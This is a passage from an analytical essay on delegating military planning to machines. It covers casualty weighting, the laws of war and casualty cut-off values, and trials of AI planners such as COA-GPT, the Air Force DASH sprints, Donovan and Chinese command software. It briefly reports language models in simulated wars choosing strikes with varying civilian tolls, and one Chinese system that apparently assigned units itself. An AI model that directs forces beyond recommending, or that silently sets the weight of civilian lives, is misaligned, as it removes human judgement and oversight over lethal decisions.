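Ranking plans by expected deaths makes no distinction between a rare disaster and a steady loss with the same average. Suppose one plan will certainly kill 70 people. Another will kill 20 people in 99 cases out of 100, but in the remaining case it breaks a dam and kills 5,020. Both have an expected toll of 70. A government might well refuse the second plan, because a flood of that size could destroy a district or widen the war, and the government would run the risk only once. A planner can add a rule against large disasters, but must then decide how large and how unlikely a disaster the rule should cover, and the order to minimise casualties doesn't specify either.

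Injuries raise a similar problem, because "casualties" normally covers the wounded as well as the dead. If the machine counts each casualty as one, a broken arm weighs as much as a death. If it counts only deaths, a plan that blinds forty people scores the same as one that leaves them unhurt. So the formula needs a second set of weights for severity, and doctors and soldiers may not agree on them.

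The sum also leaves out who bears the risk. Ten expected deaths could mean that 1,000 soldiers each face a 1 per cent chance of dying, or that 40 soldiers each face a 25 per cent chance. Over a long campaign, a machine might keep sending forward the battalion that is best at assaults. Total deaths would be lower than if it rotated units, but the soldiers in that battalion could fairly complain. French, in *War and Technology*, makes a related argument about software that sorts the wounded for treatment: the kinds of errors a system makes matter as well as the number. If the software made fewer mistakes than human medics but consistently underestimated the chances of one race or sex, she thinks deploying it would be unethical. The same objection would apply to a commander, human or machine, who kept casualties low by concentrating deaths in one group.

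### What the law requires

The laws of war require attackers to minimise harm to civilians as far as is feasible, not to minimise total casualties. The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty. Article 51 sets out the rule of proportionality, which forbids only "excessive" civilian harm. The United States accepts this rule, though it has not ratified the treaty. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, so as to avoid harming civilians or at least minimise the harm.

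In the invented example, the 200 enemy soldiers don't count in the proportionality test, because enemy combatants are lawful targets. A lawyer would ask whether 60 civilian deaths are excessive relative to the town's military value. If so, bombardment is unlawful, even if some way of counting deaths gives it the lowest total. Even if the deaths aren't excessive, Article 57 requires the army to ask whether it could take the town with fewer of them. The assault would spare 45 civilians, but the army would lose 70 more of its own soldiers. Whether that makes the assault infeasible is disputed. Several states take "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances, including military considerations. Under that reading, a commander can consider his soldiers' safety, but how much weight to give it is left unspecified.

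The law also rules out plans that the formula might choose. Suppose that deliberately bombing a residential district would kill 300 civilians but frighten the enemy into surrendering, which would save 1,000 lives. On a simple count, that is the better plan. The Protocol forbids it because armies may direct attacks only at military objectives, regardless of how many lives another attack would save. An engineer could remove unlawful plans before the software starts minimising casualties. Deliberate attacks on civilians are fairly easy to remove, but disproportionate attacks are much harder because the law doesn't define "excessive" as a number.

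Uncertainty makes the filter harder still. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, criticise treating the certainty an attacker needs as one particular threshold, which they say doesn't match how armies choose targets. A programmer who allowed every strike on a building that was 90 per cent likely to be a barracks would be writing a rule that is not in the law.

Better estimates should nonetheless help an army obey the law. Thorne (2020), in *Warriors and War Algorithms*, argues that AI's main contribution would be to make harm more foreseeable, since soldiers have a duty to minimise the harm they can foresee. An American strike in Mosul in March 2017 partly supports this. According to Defense Daily, the target was two snipers, but the bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted in the building, and more than 100 civilians died. The officer who approved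 the strike did not know the civilians were there, and the investigator concluded that he would not have approved it had he known. But bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for the two days before the strike, so software would have lacked information too. Better forecasts also don't determine how much weight to give civilian lives, so an army that knows exactly how many civilians will die still has to decide whether the town is worth it.

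### Soldiers' lives against civilians' lives

The best-known dispute about the weights comes from Israel. In *Military Ethics of Fighting Terror* (2005), the philosopher Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin, then a major general, rank the people a state should protect when it fights terrorists. The state's own civilians come first. Its soldiers come lower, but above uninvolved people in territory the state does not effectively control. Kasher and Yadlin argue that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, in Israel often a conscript, and that the state needs a strong justification for endangering him. They add that where the state has no control, it is not responsible for terrorists living and fighting among civilians, so it need not sacrifice its soldiers' lives on that account. They still require attacks to be proportionate.

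Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied in *Israel: Civilians and Combatants* (2009), after the war in Gaza that winter. They argue that who bears the risk should depend on whether people are soldiers or civilians, not on their nationality. In their view, war stays limited only while armies distinguish sharply between people who can do harm and people who can't. Soldiers must actively try not to kill civilians, and they show that they are trying by accepting some risk themselves. Margalit and Walzer's test is that an army should fight among the other side's civilians as carefully as it would among its own citizens. They imagine that Hezbollah has seized an Israeli kibbutz, vary who is trapped there, and argue that the soldiers should take the same risks for the other civilians as they would for Israelis.

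In the invented town, the first view favours bombardment if the army does not control the town and 60 civilian deaths are not excessive. The second view derives the weight of a civilian life from how the army would treat its own citizens, rather than setting a number. If the army would accept 70 more deaths among its soldiers to spare 45 of its own citizens, it values one civilian at more than about 1.56 soldiers, and the second view requires it to give foreign civilians the same weight.

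Each side has a serious difficulty. If both armies in a war adopted Kasher and Yadlin's ranking, each would shift danger from its own troops onto the other side's civilians, who are least able to protect themselves. Margalit and Walzer have to explain to a conscript's parents why the government that drafted him let him die to protect strangers, when governments favour their own citizens in most other things. The usual reply is that favouring your own people when giving help is different from favouring them when doing harm. A father may feed his own child first, but he may not push another child into the road to save his. That seems right, and it supports Margalit and Walzer at least where the army's own shells would kill the civilians. It does not settle how much extra risk soldiers must take, and Margalit and Walzer do not claim that it does.

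Human commanders can fight a whole war without settling this. In a doubtful case, one battalion commander calls for artillery and another sends a patrol, and perhaps nobody compares their decisions. A machine that minimises a sum needs a figure, and it will apply that figure in every town. This is an advantage for anyone who wants like cases treated alike, but if the figure is wrong, the machine will repeat the error everywhere.

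### Casualty thresholds

Some armies have put numbers on civilian deaths. The American military used a non-combatant casualty cut-off value, which BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* explains as the number of civilian casualties that an operation can sustain before it needs approval from senior leaders. An operation could therefore exceed the value if those leaders approved it.

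Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer, told Defense Daily that the casualty limit originated in an incident on the first day of the war in Afghanistan. On 7 October 2001 an armed drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar getting into a car with four people around him. Gersten, who headed the drone cell, took them for bodyguards. A military lawyer in Florida said that nobody could prove they weren't civilians, and Omar drove away. A few months later US Central Command held a conference to agree on limits in advance. With a limit of six, a commander could fire on a target with four possible civilians nearby without first settling whether they were civilians.

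The figures varied widely. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) cites research that strikes expected to kill 30 civilians needed top-level approval during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and that the reported figure for Afghanistan in 2008 was 35. A former officer told Military Times (*New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS*, 2016) that the value had been as high as 26 for some targets in Iraq during the troop surge that began in 2007, and nine in Afghanistan in 2010. Against Islamic State it was zero for most targets for a long time, and then up to ten in certain areas, sometimes for a matter of hours. These figures come from leaked documents and unnamed or retired officers, so they may not measure quite the same thing. Officials told Military Times that the numbers depended on the target's value and location, and the former officer added the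 local population's sensitivity to foreign troops. By Gersten's account, the value was 30 for Osama bin Laden and usually zero for a low-level commander. The numbers reflected how many civilian deaths a strategy could bear. They can't be read as measures of moral worth, since an Afghan's life was presumably worth the same in 2010 as in 2008.

The *New York Times* reported a similar number for Israel. Immediately after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the military let mid-ranking officers strike a wide range of targets where up to 20 civilians risked being killed, according to Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*. It also removed a limit on how many civilians its strikes could endanger in a day, and on a few occasions the high command approved strikes it knew would endanger as many as 100, according to Country News' *Israel loosened rules at start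 of Gaza war*. Ynet reports that the military denies the allegations. Without a daily limit, fifty strikes that each endanger 20 civilians would all be within a limit of 20 per strike, even though together they endanger 1,000.

The Pentagon dropped its cut-off values in 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily that it had not found them "effective or useful". Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch defended them as a way of forcing commanders to discuss how many civilian deaths were acceptable. Chris Woods of Airwars, which investigates civilian harm, said there was strong evidence that lower values reduced it. David Deptula, a retired general, thought the zero value used against Islamic State had prolonged the campaign and given the group more time to commit atrocities. His argument has the same form and weakness as the one about the 500 later deaths in the invented example, because nobody can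 observe how long the war would have lasted otherwise.

Marc Garlasco, who has investigated air strikes for the United Nations, said that for more than 20 years the Pentagon had not compared its forecasts of civilian deaths with the actual deaths. He also said that he used historical census figures when he worked on targeting for Iraq in 2003. The Pentagon replied that its estimates were rigorous. JTA's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7* reports that the *Times* found the Israeli military also relied on contested methods to assess the risk to civilians. If Garlasco is right, E[Cᵢ | a] is an unchecked guess, and a machine that minimises it will tend to pick the plans whose harm the model underestimates most.

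### Where the weights could come from

Neither the law nor the thresholds supply the weights, so DeWees and colleagues want commanders to write them down. In their example, a commander gives 1,000 points to destroying an enemy aircraft carrier and minus 500 to losing a fighter jet. She should then be indifferent between sinking one carrier while losing no jets and sinking two while losing two jets. If she isn't, she has to change the points until they match her judgment. Writing the points down lets anyone see later what she decided. But with fixed points, every jet counts the same, whereas a commander with ten jets left would guard them more closely than one with 200. The second carrier may also matter less than the first. She would have to revise her points as the battle went on, although she is using the machine because she doesn't have time.

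The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has tried to learn the priorities from people's choices. DARPA (2022) announced its In the Moment programme for difficult domains with no agreed right answer. The programme began with battlefield triage, the sorting of wounded people when medics cannot treat everyone at once. According to DARPA (2023), the contractors Kitware and Parallax built the algorithms and a third, CACI, ran the evaluation. The researchers give a medic a series of hard cases and work out from the answers how strongly the medic favours, say, saving the most lives. They then adjust a program to match those preferences and test whether the medic trusts it more.

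Changing the setting can change who gets treated first. *ALIGN* (2025), which presents software for adjusting language models in this way, includes a case where a thief has worse injuries than the person who tried to stop him. The unadjusted model picks the thief to be treated first, but it picks the other person when the researchers set it to give weight to moral desert.

The early results were mixed. In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (2025), Cohn, Bixler and colleagues tested two priorities: saving the most lives and favouring patients likely to recover a good quality of life. Participants did not know whether they were judging a person or a program. In a trial with 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics, a closer match did not significantly predict trust for either priority. After the team made the cases clearer, the match predicted trust for saving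 lives only. When the team scored the same data with a new method, the match predicted trust for both. Rescoring data after a disappointing result makes a chance finding more likely, so the last result needed testing on new data.

A later evaluation with different priorities is more encouraging. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports on 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. The priorities included how far a medic favours patients from his own unit and how far he favours patients who were not to blame for what happened. Participants tended to trust a program more when its priorities were closer to their own, though the correlation was only about 0.22, which would explain roughly 5 per cent of the differences in trust. They chose a matched program over an unadjusted one 85 per cent of the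 time. Because both options were machines, this result doesn't show how many medics would rather have kept the decision themselves.

The second phase, which began in April 2025 according to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, has moved to cybersecurity. The company wrote in *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) that DARPA wants people to delegate 85 per cent of decisions, up from 60 per cent in the first phase. (It is a coincidence that the medics' forced choices gave the same figure.)

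DARPA now describes the purpose of *In the Moment* as measuring whether people will delegate decisions to a machine. The programme does not measure whether they should. A medic may trust an algorithm because it shares his faults. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order of treatment, so an algorithm that copied a medic's preference for his own unit would reproduce a bias the law forbids. The problem is harder in command, where the people at risk include enemy civilians whom nobody has consulted. A machine matched to a general gives casualties the same weights the general does, and Margalit and Walzer were arguing about whether such weights are right.

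If nobody specifies how to weigh one kind of error against another, a large language model will still act on some weighting. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) used 1,248 variants of emergency triage cases to infer how much more heavily each model weighted a missed emergency than a false alarm. Clinicians could not easily predict these weightings. Telling a model which priorities to follow helped, particularly with more capable models, but not reliably. The Claude models, for example, all moved in the right direction but generally not far enough.

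Drinkall found similar differences in simulated wars. He had three language models, all now well behind the newest, choose military actions in 90 crisis simulations, and assigned each strike on a civilian or partly civilian target an expected number of civilian casualties. The average was 28.4 for LLaMA-3.1's strikes and 17.6 for Gemini-2.5's. Across the models, the average rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. These were general-purpose models in an invented crisis, so we can infer little from the figures about any military system. But they do show that an army could change how many civilians it is prepared to kill by changing its software supplier, without ever discussing the change.

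### Whether a general's orders are more complete

A general's orders leave the same things unspecified. Eisenhower's directive for the invasion did not specify how much weight to give French civilian lives or what minimum chance of success was acceptable. In the spring of 1944, his air forces planned to bomb the French railways to slow German reinforcements to Normandy, and Churchill feared the bombs would kill tens of thousands of French people. He wanted to keep the deaths below 10,000 and appealed to Roosevelt, who refused to restrict the commanders from a distance. The bombing continued. The three men settled how much risk to civilians to accept by arguing about it, and each knew roughly what the others would accept. The process is a poor model for such decisions because the people being bombed had little say in it.

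Generals can also ask a superior when their orders leave something unclear. Gersten told Defense Daily that during the war against Islamic State he sometimes woke Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to request a casualty value of 15. Austin told him every time to do what he thought best. In effect, Austin returned the judgement to the officer who knew most about the strike, and relied on that officer's training in the law. Software that treated the cut-off as a fixed limit would rule out a strike with 16 expected deaths even when the target justified them. Below the limit, it would not favour a strike with three expected deaths over one with twelve unless someone had also given it weights.

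Sometimes an officer fills a gap in an order by noticing that it doesn't fit the situation. French retells the story of Colonel Michael Campbell, an American tank commander in Somalia, who had orders to destroy three enemy tanks beside a poor settlement. As his unit approached, the turrets swung towards it, and his men urgently asked for permission to fire. He refused, without quite knowing why. Then the hatches opened and children climbed out. The enemy had abandoned the tanks during the night, and the children had been playing in them. This is one anecdote, and if there had been crews inside, his hesitation might have got his own men killed. But he held fire even though no one had written an exception for children into the order.

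A machine could copy some of this. Before choosing between bombardment and assault, the software could report that the answer changes if a civilian counts for more than 1.56 soldiers, and wait for the commander to say whether his own figure is above or below that. This would be much like Gersten's telephone call and take about as long. It works for gaps the designers knew about. Campbell's order had a gap that nobody had thought of, and nothing in a program that minimises a sum would make it stop at such a gap, because anything missing from the sum counts as zero.

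## How machines produce and rank military plans

The second condition for trusting a general is competence. It applies to machines too, because a government can give a machine a complete aim and still get bad plans from it. Eisenhower relied on a large staff to draw up and compare plans before he chose one. Software can now do some of this work, and several armed forces have tested such software against people.

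### From a map to a recommendation

For the corps that has to cross a river, a planning system would go through roughly five steps:

1. People and sensors supply a picture of the situation, with the position and strength of each unit, the terrain, and whatever they know about the enemy.
2. The system generates candidate courses of action. One might send the tanks over the northern bridge while artillery shells the far bank.
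3. A simulation or statistical model predicts what would happen under each plan.
4. A formula turns each prediction into a score, using weights of the kind that "minimise casualties" leaves open.
5. The system ranks the plans and shows the best ones to an officer, or acts on the top one.

Errors in the early steps carry through to the end. If the picture omits an enemy battery, the predicted losses will be too low for any crossing within its range, so the ranking may favour those crossings.

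Because chance matters in battle, a simulator usually runs each plan many times and averages the results. If each plan's losses vary between runs with a standard deviation of 50 deaths, averaging 100 runs leaves a standard error, the typical size of the remaining random error, of 50/√100, or 5 deaths. A gap between one plan that averages 80 deaths and another that averages 85 could then easily be due to chance. With 10,000 runs of each plan, the standard error falls to half a death, and a gap of that size is clearly real within the simulation. But if a simulated bridge can carry tanks that would break the actual bridge, more runs will make the estimate more precise without correcting that error.

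### Three ways to find a plan

The first difficulty in generating plans is the number of possible plans. A small force of 14 ground units can be assigned to four bridges in 4¹⁴ ways, about 268 million, before anyone has chosen a time or a target. A search program tries some of these in a simulator, keeps the ones that score well and tries to improve them. More advanced programs also simulate the enemy's reply to each move and the best answer to that reply, as chess programs do. Search needs a very fast simulator and a model of how the enemy behaves. Nobody has a perfect simulator of war like the one that the rules provide for chess.

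Reinforcement learning trains a program in advance, which is slow, so that it can later choose each action almost instantly. The program fights simulated battles, at first more or less at random, and receives points for good results. It gradually changes its behaviour to earn more of them. Formally, it looks for a policy π, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, that maximises E[Σₜ rₜ | π], where rₜ is the number of points it receives at time t and E is the average over possible battles. Because the program has learned to do well in the battles it practised on, it may need retraining for a new map or a different enemy.

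A large language model can write a plan from a written description of the situation because its training text includes a great deal about war. Developers can add extracts from military manuals to the prompt, the text the model receives, without retraining it. The main advantage of this method is that it needs no simulator to generate plans. However, a well-written plan may still require more fuel than the army has, so someone has to test it with a simulator or a separate calculation, or have an experienced officer review it. The three techniques are easy to combine. For instance, a language model might propose ten crossings, and a search program might then refine the best of them.

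### COA-GPT, an early test

In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) of the US Army Research Laboratory built an early planning system with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model from late 2023 that is now several generations old. They tested its plans in a version of the strategy game StarCraft II that Army researchers had modified to resemble ground combat, with the game's "siege tanks" standing in for Abrams tanks. A friendly force of 14 ground units and two aviation units had to cross a river by any of four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective in the far corner of the map.

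The model received the mission, the coordinates of the bridges, and the type, side and position of every unit, including the enemy's. It therefore started with complete and accurate information, which generals almost never have. In some versions it also received a satellite image with the forces marked on it. The prompt included brief extracts from doctrine, such as the names of the main forms of attack and defence. For each plan the model wrote a name, a summary of the strategy and one order for every unit, either to move to a point and fight anything on the way or to attack a particular enemy unit. The units followed these first orders until the battle ended.

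The scoring rule gave a plan 10 points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and 10 for each enemy unit destroyed. It subtracted 10 for each unit that retreated over a bridge and 10 for each friendly unit lost. A unit that crossed and was then destroyed therefore left the score unchanged, and if it destroyed one enemy unit first, the plan gained 10 points.

Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans for each version of the system and simulated each plan ten times. Even without human feedback, the text-only version scored higher on average than the reinforcement-learning programs that the two researchers and several colleagues had earlier trained for the same scenario. It lost more of its own units than those programs did and destroyed about as many enemy units, so under the scoring rule its lead must have come from getting more units over the bridges or having fewer turn back.

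A human expert played the scenario 15 times, lost the fewest units and destroyed the most. The best version of COA-GPT came within 3.4 per cent of the expert's average score, so a commander who looked only at the score would have thought the two nearly equal. But every version of COA-GPT had higher friendly casualties than the expert and the reinforcement-learning programs.

Goecks and Waytowich suggest that the extra losses may have occurred because COA-GPT gave each unit only one order at the start, while the expert and the other programs could change their orders throughout. That is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of this handicap from that of poor planning. A fairer test would let the model revise its orders, or stop the expert from doing so.

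The gains from human feedback are also hard to credit to the model, because the feedback contained most of a plan. In the first round, the instruction was to send both aviation units against the enemy's. In the second, it was to send only the scout to one particular bridge, split the other ground units into two groups and send them towards the enemy's artillery. The higher scores show that the model could turn a commander's instructions into orders for each unit, which is a useful staff skill, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it could have thought of the plan itself.

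COA-GPT's clearest advantage was speed. It produced a plan in seconds, while the best earlier program had needed to train through 112,000 simulated battles. Goecks and Waytowich also say it can adapt to new terrain and forces without retraining, though they tested it on one map against an enemy that mostly stayed in fixed positions. Since then, the US military has moved from testing planning programs in video games to comparing them with serving officers in timed trials.

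### The Air Force's speed trials

The US Air Force ran three experiments in 2025 called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In the first, according to ExecutiveGov, battle managers (officers who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight) worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools, then through a similar one with prototype software. This design can make the software look more effective than it is, because people may do better the second time from practice alone.

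The second experiment, in July 2025, tested the narrow task of choosing the best available weapon for an already identified target. Six companies and one military team wrote the software in two weeks. It produced recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than people working alone, with accuracy "on par with human performance", according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, about 300 per problem.

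Major General Robert Claude, whose team led the series, gave a less enthusiastic account in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He recalled that the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the operators produced three in 16 minutes. (The official "30 times" must refer to something else.) But he said the machine's options "weren't necessarily completely viable", and gave the example of choosing an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. He attributed some of this to the short preparation time and expected later versions to take such factors into account.

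The third experiment is the most relevant to command, because the software had to generate whole courses of action, including the movement of aircraft to new bases and strikes that combined aircraft with cyber and space support. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. The Air Force's own release, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that the software took under a minute and that the best machine solutions were 97 per cent "viable" and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and only 48 per cent of their options met the standard.

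These impressive figures compare the best machine results with typical human ones. With seven teams competing, the top result would look good partly by luck, and the release gives no viability figures for the others. Henley also doesn't say who judged the plans, whether the judges knew which ones came from a machine, or how many plans they judged. If trained officers did produce unworkable plans more than half the time, the release doesn't show whether they were using unfamiliar procedures, working under unusual time pressure, or simply worse at this task than anyone had assumed.

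The organisers observed no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output. But the simulation could not fully represent weather, so people added its effects by hand, announcing events such as an airfield closure. Claude's example from the previous experiment was about weather, so the 97 per cent is weak evidence that the developers had solved that problem. One operator, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the output "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. That description fits an assistant that produces a quick first draft better than it fits a commander.

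"Viable" is also a low standard for a plan. Both the bombardment and the infantry assault in the invented town were viable, yet they differed by 70 soldiers' lives and 45 civilians' lives. The published DASH figures don't measure whether the software ranked the better of two workable plans first. Ranking matters more as the number of options grows. If software generates 300 options and an officer has time to read only the top three, the officer never considers the other 297.

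### The trials of 2026

In a new experiment in May 2026, the Air Force linked several tools written by different companies, using its own software to pass data between them. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that one program identified what was on the battlefield, a second matched weapons or other capabilities to it, and a third generated courses of action. Captain Adam Sochia said a tasking that had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour the week before now took so much less time that they could finish five or six. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said the data analysis was unfinished but early trends resembled the earlier results.

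Linking programs makes their reliability more important. If, hypothetically, each of the three were right 90 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, the chain would be right only 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The actual figure could be higher if a later program corrects an earlier one's mistakes, or lower if the programs share a weakness.

In a 2026 DASH, a Space Force officer led the crew, and the rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may use force, changed while the scenario was running. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no figures for speed or viability. Ohlund said that the programme's future experiments would move beyond "simple, reactive scenarios" to ambiguous problems in which people must weigh trade-offs and no answer is perfect. Eisenhower's decision about the paratroops was a problem of that kind, but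 the 2025 results seem to come mostly from simpler ones.

### The Army War College's tests

In May 2025, researchers at the US Army War College tested a language-model system on work closer to a general's, with much worse results. They used Donovan, made by the company Scale AI, in a week-long wargame with staff officers from the Army headquarters responsible for North America. It was the first classified wargame focused on war plans at that level, according to the college's *Issue Papers*.

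*Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) describes three failures in Donovan. When officers asked how long a movement would take, it produced a plausible answer instead of calculating one. It handled spatial problems poorly, which made its movement tables even less reliable. These errors are serious because an army that misjudges how fast its units can move may send them into battle one at a time. Donovan also could not retain earlier rounds of work unless people managed its memory.

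The difference from the Air Force's results probably has more to do with the software than with the services. The Air Force's developers built tools for one narrow task and adjusted them while watching the operators. Donovan was a general-purpose system, and the programme that paid for the licences could not pay Scale AI to fix the faults. Its arithmetic looks fixable, because developers can connect a language model to an ordinary program that calculates routes and times. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, accept that the technology has improved since the test. The May 2025 results are therefore good evidence against giving that version of Donovan a staff's job, but they show little about what a better-equipped system could do.

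In a second game, on 18 July 2025, a team planning for the Pacific asked Donovan, then running OpenAI's GPT-4o, for a plan as soon as the organisers allowed it. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and the players took half an hour to notice. A program connected to Donovan could have checked the plan against the available supplies, but only if someone had listed them.

The Small Wars Journal (2026) gives a more favourable account of a November 2025 wargame at the Army's Command and General Staff College, where AI helped planners get through more work and novices apply doctrine more deeply. Both accounts could be right, because novices gain most from a tool that can draw on the manual, while experienced staff officers already know the manual and need correct numbers.

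### China's laboratory commander

Chinese researchers have gone furthest in letting a program command, although only in simulation. Chen, in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*, describes a project at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang that became public in 2024. The program holds supreme command in large computer wargames involving every branch of the Chinese military, though this does not show that it commands well. Its designers, led by the engineer Jia Chenxing, modelled it on human commanders, including their personalities and flaws. That makes sense for a program that stands in for a general in simulations, but an army that wanted to plan better than its generals would have little reason to copy their flaws.

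The program must stay in the laboratory because Chinese policy reserves command of the armed forces for the Communist Party. According to War on the Rocks, the military's official newspaper regularly says that machines may draft options but final authority and responsibility belong to the human commander.

In April 2026 the press reported on a more practical system, which Chinese military researchers have built into command software for battalions. It combines a language model with changing maps of the battlefield to work out what the commander most needs to know. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială militară a Chinei i-a depășit pe comandanții umani*, a Romanian report that draws on the South China Morning Post, says that the researchers compared the system with five officers, who averaged 12 years of service, in a simulated amphibious landing. The system sped up the cycle of observing, deciding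 and acting by 43 per cent, and recalled key data with more than 90 per cent accuracy when jamming disrupted communications.

In one episode, the system detected an enemy armoured battalion on the move and flagged that the location of the enemy's reserves was unknown. Digi24 reports that it then recommended sending reconnaissance units to find them. La República's *China prueba una IA militar que toma decisiones en combate* (2026) reports that it assigned the units itself, which would mean it was already directing forces rather than making a recommendation an officer could reject. Both reports are second-hand, so the difference may just be loose wording.

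Five officers are too few to support a general claim about human commanders, and the researchers were testing their own system. They acknowledge that it depends heavily on historical data and may perform poorly in situations without precedent, according to La República. They also acknowledge a "cold start" problem, since the system has no past decisions to draw on when a commander is new. Unprecedented situations and new commanders are both regular occurrences in war.

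### Prediction and judgement

Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay (2022) argue in *Prediction and Judgment* that AI will make people more important in war. In their account, AI makes prediction easier, and prediction means filling in missing information, such as where the enemy's reserves are. A decision also needs judgement, by which they mean determining what to aim for and how much each outcome matters. Judgement becomes more valuable as prediction gets easier, just as roads became more valuable when cars got cheaper. They expect automation to work best where data are good and people can state their goals clearly in advance, but they think both conditions are usually missing in command.

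COA-GPT supports them quite well, because people decided that losing a friendly unit should subtract as many points as destroying an enemy unit added, and gave the feedback that improved the plans. The DASH results fit too, since the Air Force chose well-defined tasks and did well on them.

But an army may not use more judgement just because judgement has become more valuable. By Sochia's account, his team used the time the tool saved to complete five or six taskings rather than to think harder about one, which left about ten minutes for each. People can also put their judgement into a scoring rule once and then let software apply it thousands of times. That judgement is still human, as Goldfarb and Lindsay could rightly reply, but it is the judgement of whoever wrote the rule, perhaps years before the battle, and the general on the spot might add nothing to it.

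### Inference without precedent

Wilcox and Metcalf of the Army War College agree with Hunter and Bowen that learning from examples can never produce abductive reasoning, and they offer a case. On 1 July 2025, a class of Army strategists used the model Donovan to help plan the American response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Neither the students nor the model brought up Taiwan, although the attack might have been related to it. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that the model could not infer the connection because nothing in the scenario mentioned Taiwan, and that no amount of prompting would have helped.

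This is a weak test of the claim. Taiwan is one of the most written-about subjects in Chinese-American relations, so a model trained on large amounts of text had many examples connecting the two. Its failure looks more like poor selection of what to include than an inability to reason beyond its data. The students also missed Taiwan, which does not show that they are incapable of abduction. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal.

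In the Chinese landing exercise, the system compared the enemy's movements with military doctrine and drew attention to something that was missing. This seems to be a counterexample, but if doctrine says that an attacking force keeps a reserve and the map shows none, a simple checklist could detect the gap. Working out from a few odd details that the armoured battalion was a decoy would be closer to abduction. In a proper test, experimenters would give officers and machines the same fragments of a deception that neither had met before, and compare their explanations. None of the published trials did this. Ohlund's planned experiments on ambiguous problems might, if the Air Force publishes the results.

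### The quality of the simulation

In 2023 Sparrow and Henschke argued that the obstacle was instead the poor realism of the simulations. Later trials support this view better than the claim about abduction. COA-GPT was tested against an enemy that hardly moved, with the whole map visible, and the Air Force had to announce the weather by hand in its trial. Language models can generate plans without a simulator, but ranking the plans still requires one, because someone has to predict how many soldiers would be lost under each.

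The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University uses language models to automate the writing and replaying of wargame scenarios, according to the Small Wars Journal. This would let an army run many more games, but more games would not correct a wrong assumption that they all share. To correct such an assumption, an army has to compare its predictions with what happened in real operations. Marc Garlasco said the Pentagon had not done this for civilian deaths.

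Human commanders have no accurate simulator either. Leigh-Mallory's forecast of the paratroops' losses was badly wrong, but Eisenhower did not need an exact figure to decide to send them. A planning system could also manage without exact forecasts by looking for plans that work under many different assumptions, rather than the plan that scores best under one set. Its simulations could therefore be inaccurate and still be good enough for it to choose better plans than a general would. No published trial has yet compared the two on the outcome of a real operation.

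## When automated decisions waste lives, time or force

A plan can achieve its aim and still waste lives, time or force. On 11 November 1918, in the last hours before the armistice took effect, the American general William Wright had his division take the French town of Stenay, partly because he had heard that his men could bathe there. The attack left more than 300 dead and wounded. The armistice gave the Germans 15 days to leave France, so the division could soon have walked in without a fight.

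Wright's decision was inefficient, meaning that it lost more lives or used more time or force than an available alternative would have for the same result. The commander must have been able to see the alternative with the information he had, because bad luck doesn't make a sound plan wasteful. The alternative must also be no worse in other respects. If a river crossing saves 20 soldiers but takes two days longer, whether it is the better choice depends on the relative importance of lives and time.

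Software can make inefficient decisions when its data are out of date, when it optimizes for a poor measure of success, when it meets conditions its developers did not anticipate, when the enemy deceives it, or when the same fault recurs everywhere the program runs. Generals have made the first four kinds of mistake too, but the fifth may be particular to software.

### Stale data and the school in Minab

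Planning software treats outdated records as current unless developers make it check each record's age. Faster processing does not correct outdated records, and it leaves people less time to recheck them.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard base. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

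The faults in the data are fairly clear. American records still classed the site as military. A Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), reports that an analyst noticed changes there as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Straight Arrow News reports that CNN's sources said the targeting systems also held warnings that some Iranian records were out of date, and that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require.

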